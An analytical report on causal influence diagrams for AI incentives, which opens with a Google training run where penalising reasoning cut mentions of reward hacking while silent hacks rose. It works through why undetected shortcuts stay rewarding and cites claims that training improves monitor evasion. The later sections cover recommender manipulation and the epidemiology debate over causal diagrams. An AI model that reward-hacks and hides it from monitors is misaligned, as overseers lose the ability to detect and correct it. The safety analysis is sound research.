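Google published a natural test case in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). During training, the frequency of words associated with reward hacking fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

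The following diagram is this report's own, not Google's. Its decision node is the model's response, which includes the reasoning and the solution. Its two chance nodes are whether the model takes a shortcut and whether the reasoning mentions it. The task score and the penalty are utility nodes.

| Arrow | Penalty based on the solution only | Penalty based on the reasoning too |
|---|---|---|
| Response → shortcut taken | yes | yes |
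| Response → shortcut mentioned | yes | yes |
| Shortcut taken → task score | yes | yes |
| Shortcut taken → penalty | yes | yes |
| Shortcut mentioned → penalty | no | yes |

Without the last arrow, no path runs from the response through the mention to either utility node, so the test rules out an instrumental control incentive on mentioning shortcuts. Adding the arrow makes one possible. Since a penalty lowers the reward, training should make the model mention shortcuts less. The result for taking shortcuts is the same in both columns, so we can't tell from the diagram whether the accident would make them more or less common.

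Numbers show why. Suppose a shortcut raises the expected score by 0.3 and the penalty is 0.5. A judge that sees only the solution catches 20% of shortcuts, and one that also sees the reasoning catches 80% of those the model mentions. Honest work is worth 0 on this scale, and the shortcuts are worth:

either kind, judge sees only the solution: 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2

mentioned, judge sees the reasoning: 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.1

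unmentioned, judge sees the reasoning: 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2

The penalty on reasoning makes open shortcuts not worth taking but doesn't change the expected reward for silent ones. If the judge could catch 70% of silent shortcuts from the solution alone, they would be worth −0.05 and honest work would be best, even though the diagram's arrows would be the same. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) analyses this kind of training more generally and finds that it can favour breaking a safety rule whenever that brings more reward than keeping it, after expected penalties. Baum adds that further training may make a system better at evading the monitor.

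Google had something close to the comparison in the table. In a similar run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the added arrow caused the fall in mentions. To tell whether it also caused the rise in hacking, we would need to compare the number of hacks in the two runs.

The diagram also doesn't give the size of the effect. An optimal policy under the assumed numbers would never mention a shortcut, but at the end of Google's run the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of them. If the 26% rise in signs of hacking reflects an equal rise in hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 silent and 89 mentioned, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 silent and 80 mentioned. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while openly mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. The 61% fall in hacking-related words would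 then overstate the decline in open hacking, perhaps because the model came to describe its hacks in fewer or milder words.

The prediction about mentions also depends on which variables the modeller chooses. A modeller might well have drawn a single node for all of the reasoning, with an arrow to the solution because reasoning helps the model solve the task. The diagram would then admit an incentive to control the reasoning with or without the penalty, so the accident would not change the test's result. To get the useful answer, the modeller has to separate how the reasoning helps with the solution from what it reveals to a judge, and has to suspect that a model's reasoning can help with the solution without revealing those things.

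This diagram explains a result that was already known. Farquhar and colleagues had already warned in 2025 of the general danger that ordinary training against a monitor could make bad behaviour harder to detect. A developer who had drawn the two columns before the run would have had a specific reason to check whether the judge could see the reasoning. Google gives the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. That policy removes the last arrow in the table but doesn't change the model's incentive to take shortcuts.

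## Explicit assumptions and the skill of modelling

Tom Everitt, who co-wrote many of the papers on causal influence diagrams, agrees with critics that inferring causes is hard and that software is unlikely to do it automatically any time soon. In reply to a critic of *Discovering Agents*, he said that the diagrams were never meant for inferring graphs automatically. He thinks their main value is in making informal, philosophical arguments "crisp" by expressing the assumptions and inferences in a simple formal language.

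Everitt has also looked at ordinary information-flow diagrams, and was surprised by how hard it was to make them precise. An arrow in a flowchart may mean that data passes between two components, or only that one runs after the other. Arrows in a causal diagram have an exact meaning. If there is no arrow from X to Y, the modeller claims that changing X while the other variables stay fixed would not change Y, and a critic can try to show that this is false.

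The defence works only if the modeller puts the important assumption in the diagram and readers examine it.

### The recommender diagram as a test case

The diagram of the recommender rewarded for predicted clicks is a fair test of whether diagrams make assumptions explicit, because the researchers who drew it knew the method well and others later found two faults in it. Armstrong and Gorman, who were outside the original research group, used their mobile game to show that the same redesign can fail when the diagram lacks an important variable. Kenton and colleagues, who belong to that group, found that the diagram fits two ways of training the click predictor, one of which teaches the recommender to shift opinions. The arrows showed neither the missing variable nor the choice of training method, so the diagram left both assumptions implicit.

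Prose might have exposed the training problem sooner. Suppose the paper had no diagram and just explained that the recommender's reward is the number of clicks a model predicts from the user's original opinions. A reader who saw the word "predicts" might ask what the model learned from. An arrow into a node called "predicted clicks" is less likely to prompt that question, because it shows only what the finished predictor takes as input. Everitt and colleagues suggested their safeguard in the paper's text, so a reader who looked only at the diagram would have missed it.

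The missing variable would probably have been just as easy to overlook in prose. The sentence "The AI assumes the player's original ranking of weapons" is as reassuring as the diagram. But the diagram did help with the argument that followed. Armstrong and Gorman could express their objection by adding one node, Holtman could answer by restoring one arrow and adding another, and readers could work out what followed from each version.

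The 2019 commenter argued for using the text when a diagram can't be understood without it, based on experience drafting a hierarchical diagram for systems that learn human values. That diagram suited a few standard cases but was more trouble than it was worth for the rest. The recommender diagram partly supports this view, since readers did need the text. But nobody could have applied the graphical tests using the text alone, and some of those tests give results that are hard to reach in words.

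Berkson's bias is a well-known example from epidemiology. Suppose that 10% of people have disease A, that 10% independently have disease B, and that a hospital admits everyone who has either. Every patient without A must have B, but only 10% of patients with A have B. A researcher who studied only patients could conclude that A protects against B. In a diagram, both diseases have arrows into hospital admission, so admission is a collider, and studying only patients opens the path between the diseases, just as seeing the hallway lamp connected its two switches. Pearce and Lawlor (2017), in *Causal inference*, report that epidemiologists used to approach such problems with words, probabilities and numerical examples, and that diagrams make them relatively easy to understand. This is the judgement of two experienced researchers rather than an experimental result.

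A diagram therefore has the clearest advantage over prose when the answer depends on what the agent observes. A developer can explain in one sentence that posts change opinions and opinions change clicks. It takes longer to explain why the grade predictor has no use for an applicant's gender, which it observes, while its predictions may be affected by race, which it doesn't.

### The same dispute in epidemiology

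Epidemiologists use causal diagrams mainly to decide which variables to adjust for. A study of whether coffee causes heart disease should adjust for smoking if smokers drink more coffee, because smoking also causes heart disease. Smoking is then a confounder, a common cause of coffee drinking and heart disease.

In 2016 Nancy Krieger and George Davey Smith criticised their field's growing reliance on these diagrams and the formal theory behind them. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* (Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce, 2016) accepted that the formal methods are useful for particular problems, but warned that a field restricted to one approach would ask fewer questions and accept fewer kinds of evidence.

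One complaint in the debate, which Armstrong and Gorman also make, is that a diagram gives no information about variables its author left out. One of the diagrams under discussion omitted fathers' characteristics, ethnicity, respiratory infections and socioeconomic position. Pearl (2018), in *Comments on “The Tale Wagged by the DAG”*, replied that this is true of every scientific model, and that a model that produced information its author never intended would be a disaster. He argued that researchers can easily add a variable when they learn of one, and that they can find and repair mistakes quickly because a diagram displays its assumptions and shows which of them data can test.

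In *FACEing reality*, Krieger and Davey Smith (2017) accept that the diagrams can be very useful tools, but agree with other commentators that a diagram can mislead if nobody has a well-formed theory of why one node causes another. They quote the biologist Lancelot Hogben's 1933 warning about people who hide unsupported assumptions behind "an impressive façade of flawless algebra". They also call some of the usual assumptions heroic, such as that a study has measured every confounder.

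The best evidence on the other side is that formal methods have exposed hidden assumptions in older methods. Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt (2017), in *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, give the example of feedback. Suppose doctors prescribe a drug for high blood pressure. The drug lowers blood pressure, which affects the next prescription. Standard methods of adjusting for blood pressure assume that no such feedback exists. Researchers who wrote the assumptions down saw how implausible this one was and developed better methods, which are increasingly common.

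As Pearl says, no model can include what its author never thought of. Neither can a paragraph of prose, so this limit gives no reason to prefer diagrams. The case for diagrams depends on his other claim, that they make mistakes quicker to find and repair. They can do this only if researchers explain why they drew each arrow and then test what the diagram implies.

### What published diagrams contain

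Modellers seldom publish evidence for the arrows in their causal diagrams or report checking the diagrams against data. *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders* (Tennant, Murray and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 234 health research articles from 1999 to 2017 that reported using causal diagrams. Only 144 (62%) made a diagram available, and eight of those cited evidence for at least one arrow. None of the articles reported checking whether a diagram was compatible with the data.

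The median diagram had 12 nodes and 29 arrows. Twelve variables in a fixed order have 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 possible arrows, so a modeller who draws 29 is claiming that the other 37 influences don't exist. In 25 of the diagrams, at least one node combined several variables, which can cause the problems with merged variables described earlier.

*Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals* (Deng and Du, 2026) examined 72 diagrams from four of the most prestigious medical journals. For 11 diagrams, the articles cited published evidence for the arrows. For another 11 they mentioned evidence without citing it, and for the other 50 they specified none. Only about 26 articles stated that the researchers had drawn the diagram while designing the study. In 39 cases, the researchers adjusted for different variables from the ones their diagram called for. Some lacked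 the necessary data, but in 23 cases they adjusted for extra variables, seven times for ones that were not in the diagram.

These figures are evidence against the claim that drawing a diagram makes researchers examine their assumptions. They also show that publishing a diagram is useful, because Deng and Du could find the 39 discrepancies only by comparing each analysis with its diagram. Deng and Du did not measure how much the discrepancies affected the studies' results, and some researchers may have had good evidence for their arrows without reporting it.

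A single diagram also doesn't show how much competent people might disagree. *Let's DAG in*, an article on behavioural ecology, describes a project in which 174 research teams analysed the same two datasets. Their estimates varied widely and sometimes pointed in opposite directions, partly because the teams included different variables. The article suggests that a diagram would help reviewers tell a statistical mistake from a disagreement about how the world works. The models it reviewed had six variables on average. Even if everyone agrees on the order of six variables, there are 15 possible arrows between them, and so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible diagrams.

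The 174 teams chose statistical models and did not all draw diagrams, so the project is only indirect evidence of how much diagrams differ. *Reflection on modern methods* (Rodrigues, Kreif and colleagues, 2022) gives a more direct comparison from health services research. A diagram based on published studies and one based on experts' knowledge shared some confounders, but each included some that the other lacked. Experts who cannot agree may produce more than one diagram.

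### How people use diagrams

Even a correct diagram is useful only if people reason well with it. *Treating symptoms or root causes* (Müller, 2026) reviews experiments on this. In some, people controlled a simulated system such as a chemical plant, and a diagram of its causal relations helped only in certain circumstances or not at all. In others, people chose between ways to handle an everyday problem, such as keeping a healthy weight, and often did no better with a diagram than without one. They relied on their own beliefs and preferences as well as the diagram. Diagrams did help in a study of diagnosis, where both expert clinicians and novices used them to look for more informative symptoms.

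Müller suspected that many of these tasks had been too easy to need a diagram. In one, the options for keeping a healthy weight included ordering takeaway pizza. She therefore tested 47 people on a subject they knew nothing about, trimming horses' hooves. An overgrown part of a hoof can act as a lever and tear the neighbouring parts, and bacteria then infect the cracks. Trimming the overgrown part treats a cause of the infection, while disinfecting the crack treats the symptom. Participants rated six treatments for each of five problems and chose the best. Each participant had a different kind of information for each problem, ranging from no diagram to one with 18 to 20 nodes.

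| Information about each treatment | Chose to treat the symptom | Chose a root cause near the problem (two options) | Chose a root cause further back | Chose a useless or harmful treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 15 | 2 | 5 |
| Whether it helps or harms | 18 | 28 | 1 | 0 |
| The main mechanism as well | 22 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Each step of the mechanism | 22 | 16 | 9 | 0 |
| Each step, within the full diagram | 22 | 14 | 11 | 0 |

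The simplest diagram, with at most one link between treatment and problem, was enough to stop people from choosing useless or harmful treatments. It also raised the number who chose to treat any root cause from 17 to 29. Further detail reduced that number to 25, although more people chose the cause furthest back. In every condition, more people chose to treat the symptom than chose any other single option. Some participants said afterwards that they had mainly checked whether a link showed a helpful or harmful effect, or had picked the treatment with the fewest steps.

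The preference for treating symptoms may have been reasonable, because an infected crack needs disinfecting. Müller also expects experts not to share this preference. The diagrams may not be causing the problem, since some studies have found similar difficulties when people read the same causal information as text.

Readers of an incentive diagram usually want to know whether a path exists, which is close to the question that Müller's participants answered well. Her review also reports that adding one or two nodes to a simple diagram can make it harder to use. The mechanised graph that Kenton and colleagues drew for the recommender has this drawback, because it has ten nodes instead of five. Highlighting the relevant nodes might help, as it did in one earlier study.

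However, none of the experiments that Müller describes tested Everitt's defence directly. Participants made choices using diagrams they were given, but nobody asked them to find a mistake in one. A direct test would be to give AI developers a description of a training setup with a known flaw, add a diagram for half of them, and compare how many in each group found the flaw. It would also be worth asking some of them to draw the diagram themselves, since people may learn more from drawing one than from reading one.

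### What the modeller has to do

Carey advises researchers to start with a safety problem and use incentive concepts where they help, instead of developing the concepts and then looking for applications. For example, researchers may want AI systems to explain their decisions. The test for response incentives could show which observations might influence an optimal system's decision. But they would also need to know how much each observation matters, and whether the system can explain itself, which has little to do with incentives. Starting from the problem makes researchers more likely to notice these gaps. Choosing the problem needs no mathematics, but it determines what the diagram must contain. A company worried about manipulation needs a node for users' opinions, and a company worried about privacy needs nodes for the facts its system could learn about users.

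The modeller next chooses the variables. Kenton and colleagues also advise including the things an agent can use to exert influence, such as a recommender's posts, and the things people value for their own sake, such as a user's preferences. The values of each variable should cover every possibility without overlapping. "Left-wing" and "extreme" would be poor values for a user's opinions, because some users are both and others are neither. Modellers should also distinguish a variable from the rule that produces it, and a goal from a means to that goal.

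Epidemiologists have argued about how strictly to apply the rule that modellers should know how to measure and change each variable. Daniel and colleagues say that researchers should be able to specify a change precisely, but need not be able to carry it out. By that standard, a modeller could include users' opinions without being able to set them directly, as long as it is clear what a given change in them would mean. All of this takes some logic and a good knowledge of the system, but hardly any mathematics.

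The modeller then has to justify the arrows, including the missing ones. A missing arrow is a stronger claim than a drawn one, because it rules out an influence that a drawn arrow would only allow. The diagram for the recommender rewarded for predicted clicks has five variables and six arrows, which leaves four missing arrows. It supports two conclusions: the recommender has no instrumental control incentive on influenced opinions, and the user's original opinions have no value of information for it. The table shows which of these conclusions each missing arrow supports.

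| Missing arrow | What the gap means | How this could be false | Conclusions that would no longer hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions → posts | The recommender learns about the user's opinions only from the stored model | It also receives the user's answers to a survey | Neither |
| Original opinions → predicted clicks | The predictor learns about these opinions only from the stored model | The predictor receives the survey answers | No value of information |
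| Model of original opinions → influenced opinions | The stored model affects the user only through posts | The site shows users a profile of their supposed interests | Neither |
| Influenced opinions → predicted clicks | The prediction doesn't respond to changes in opinion | The predictor receives the comments the user writes after seeing the post | Both |

A developer with limited time should therefore investigate the last gap first. Tracing paths in the diagram is enough to show that this gap matters for instrumental control. The results for value of information require d-separation, and most people would want to check them with software.

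Developers can also test some gaps against data. Pearl recommends this, but none of the articles in the review by Tennant and colleagues reported doing it. If the last gap is correct, two users with the same stored model who see the same posts should have the same predicted clicks, even if only one has changed their mind. A difference would show that the diagram is wrong. But a predictor trained on how earlier users reacted to extreme posts would also pass, because it ignores the current user's later opinions.

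A single kind of evidence is unlikely to be enough to support the arrows that concern human behaviour. Krieger and Davey Smith recommend testing a causal claim with several kinds of study whose biases are unrelated. To check whether posts change opinions, a company could combine a randomised experiment with records from a period when a technical fault stopped the recommender from working. Pearl agrees with combining evidence, but argues that doing it properly requires causal diagrams. This work can involve a lot of statistics, though little of it comes from the theory of incentives.

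Redrawing the diagram in more detail can reveal an assumption that no arrow represents. Suppose the modeller divides predicted clicks into three nodes: the records of how earlier users behaved, the predictor trained on those records, and its prediction for the current user. A reader can then ask whether the records include users whose opinions changed after an extreme post. If they do, the modeller should add a node for those users' opinions, with an arrow into the records. The test will still rule out an instrumental control incentive on the current user's opinions, because a post shown today cannot change yesterday's records. But the new diagram shows that the predictor has learned from changes in opinion, which the original diagram left out. The modeller needs to know how the company built its predictor to split the node this way, but doesn't need any mathematics.

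Finally, the modeller can list the rival diagrams and report what holds in all of them. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, a guide for health researchers, says that several diagrams can represent the same research question, depending on the researchers' assumptions. If a developer is unsure about all four gaps in the recommender diagram, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible diagrams. The recommender has no instrumental control incentive on influenced opinions in the eight diagrams without the arrow from influenced opinions to predicted clicks. Original opinions have no value of information only in the four that also lack the arrow from original opinions to predicted clicks.

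These numbers are not probabilities, because some of the 16 diagrams may be far more plausible than others. But they lead to a more useful report than a single diagram would. The developer can say that the recommender has no incentive to influence opinions if predicted clicks don't respond to changes in opinion, whatever the truth about the other three gaps.

For instrumental control, the developer needs to test only one of the eight diagrams, the one that contains all of the other three doubtful arrows, because removing arrows can't introduce this incentive. This shortcut doesn't work for value of information when the doubtful arrows include information links.

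The mathematics helps most in this comparison, because it separates the assumptions that matter for a conclusion from those that don't. Few people could do that by eye in a diagram with 12 nodes and 37 gaps. But the comparison can include only diagrams that somebody has thought of. All 16 versions of the recommender diagram have the same five variables, so comparing them wouldn't reveal a missing one.

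### Constructing a diagram by rule

*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (Vassend, 2026) proposes a rule for placing the utility nodes, which could replace part of the modeller's judgement. The rule is based on the idea that causal knowledge should guide what people value. Someone who believes a pill cures headaches will value it more when they have a headache. If they learn that the pill has no effect, having a headache should no longer change how much they value it.

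Vassend defines the value of x given y as the value that x adds once y is already there:

u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y)

The proposed condition is that once a variable's direct effects are fixed, nothing else affects the value it adds, except possibly its own causes. In Vassend's example, a doctor gives a patient an antibiotic, which may relieve the symptoms or cause an adverse reaction. A risk factor makes the adverse reaction more likely. Before the doctor knows how the patient will respond, the risk factor matters a great deal to whether the drug is worth giving. But if we know that the symptoms improved and there was no adverse reaction, the risk factor makes no difference to the value of having given the drug.

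This is a mirror image of the standard rule for probabilities, under which a variable's direct causes make it independent of everything that is not downstream of it. Vassend exploits the similarity by reversing all the arrows and applying d-separation. If the condition holds, total utility is a sum with one term for each variable:

u(X₁, …, Xₙ) = Σᵢ u(Xᵢ | direct effects of Xᵢ)

The procedure for drawing the diagram follows from this sum:

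1. Take a causal graph and a list of the variables that add value of their own.
2. Create a utility node for each variable on the list.
3. Draw arrows into that node from the variable itself and from each of its direct effects.

In the antibiotic example, the list contains symptom relief, the adverse reaction, the length of the hospital stay and the patient's welfare, so the diagram has four utility nodes. The antibiotic has no utility node because it matters only for its effects.

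The sum also reduces the number of values that someone has to specify. With 12 yes-or-no variables, there are 2¹² = 4,096 combinations to evaluate, but if each variable has at most two direct effects, Vassend's method needs at most 12 × 2³ = 96 judgements. Repairs are easier too, because a modeller who adds an effect that the graph had left out only has to recheck the values of that effect and its direct causes.

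The rule takes the causal graph as given and requires it to be "value sufficient", Vassend's term for a graph that includes every shared effect of any two of its variables. Suppose orange juice and a medicine together cause a nasty side effect. A modeller who leaves the side effect out of the graph will wrongly treat the value of the juice as independent of the medicine. To include it, the modeller must already know about it, just as the developers of the mobile game needed to know about gameplay knowledge. Vassend describes value sufficiency as a tentative assumption that depends on facts about the system, and leaves uncertainty about the graph to future work.

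The modeller must also list the valued variables. For the recommender rewarded for actual clicks, if the developers list only clicks, the rule creates one utility node with an arrow from clicks. If they also list the user's influenced opinions, the rule adds another utility node with arrows from opinions and clicks. The rule doesn't determine whether opinions belong on the list, which nodes are decisions, or what the agent observes.

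Vassend's condition is about what a rational decision-maker should value, whereas an AI system's training reward can depend on anything its developers choose. Once they have written the reward, they can tell from the code which arrows point into the utility node, so they don't need the condition. It could be more useful earlier, while they are deciding what the reward should depend on.
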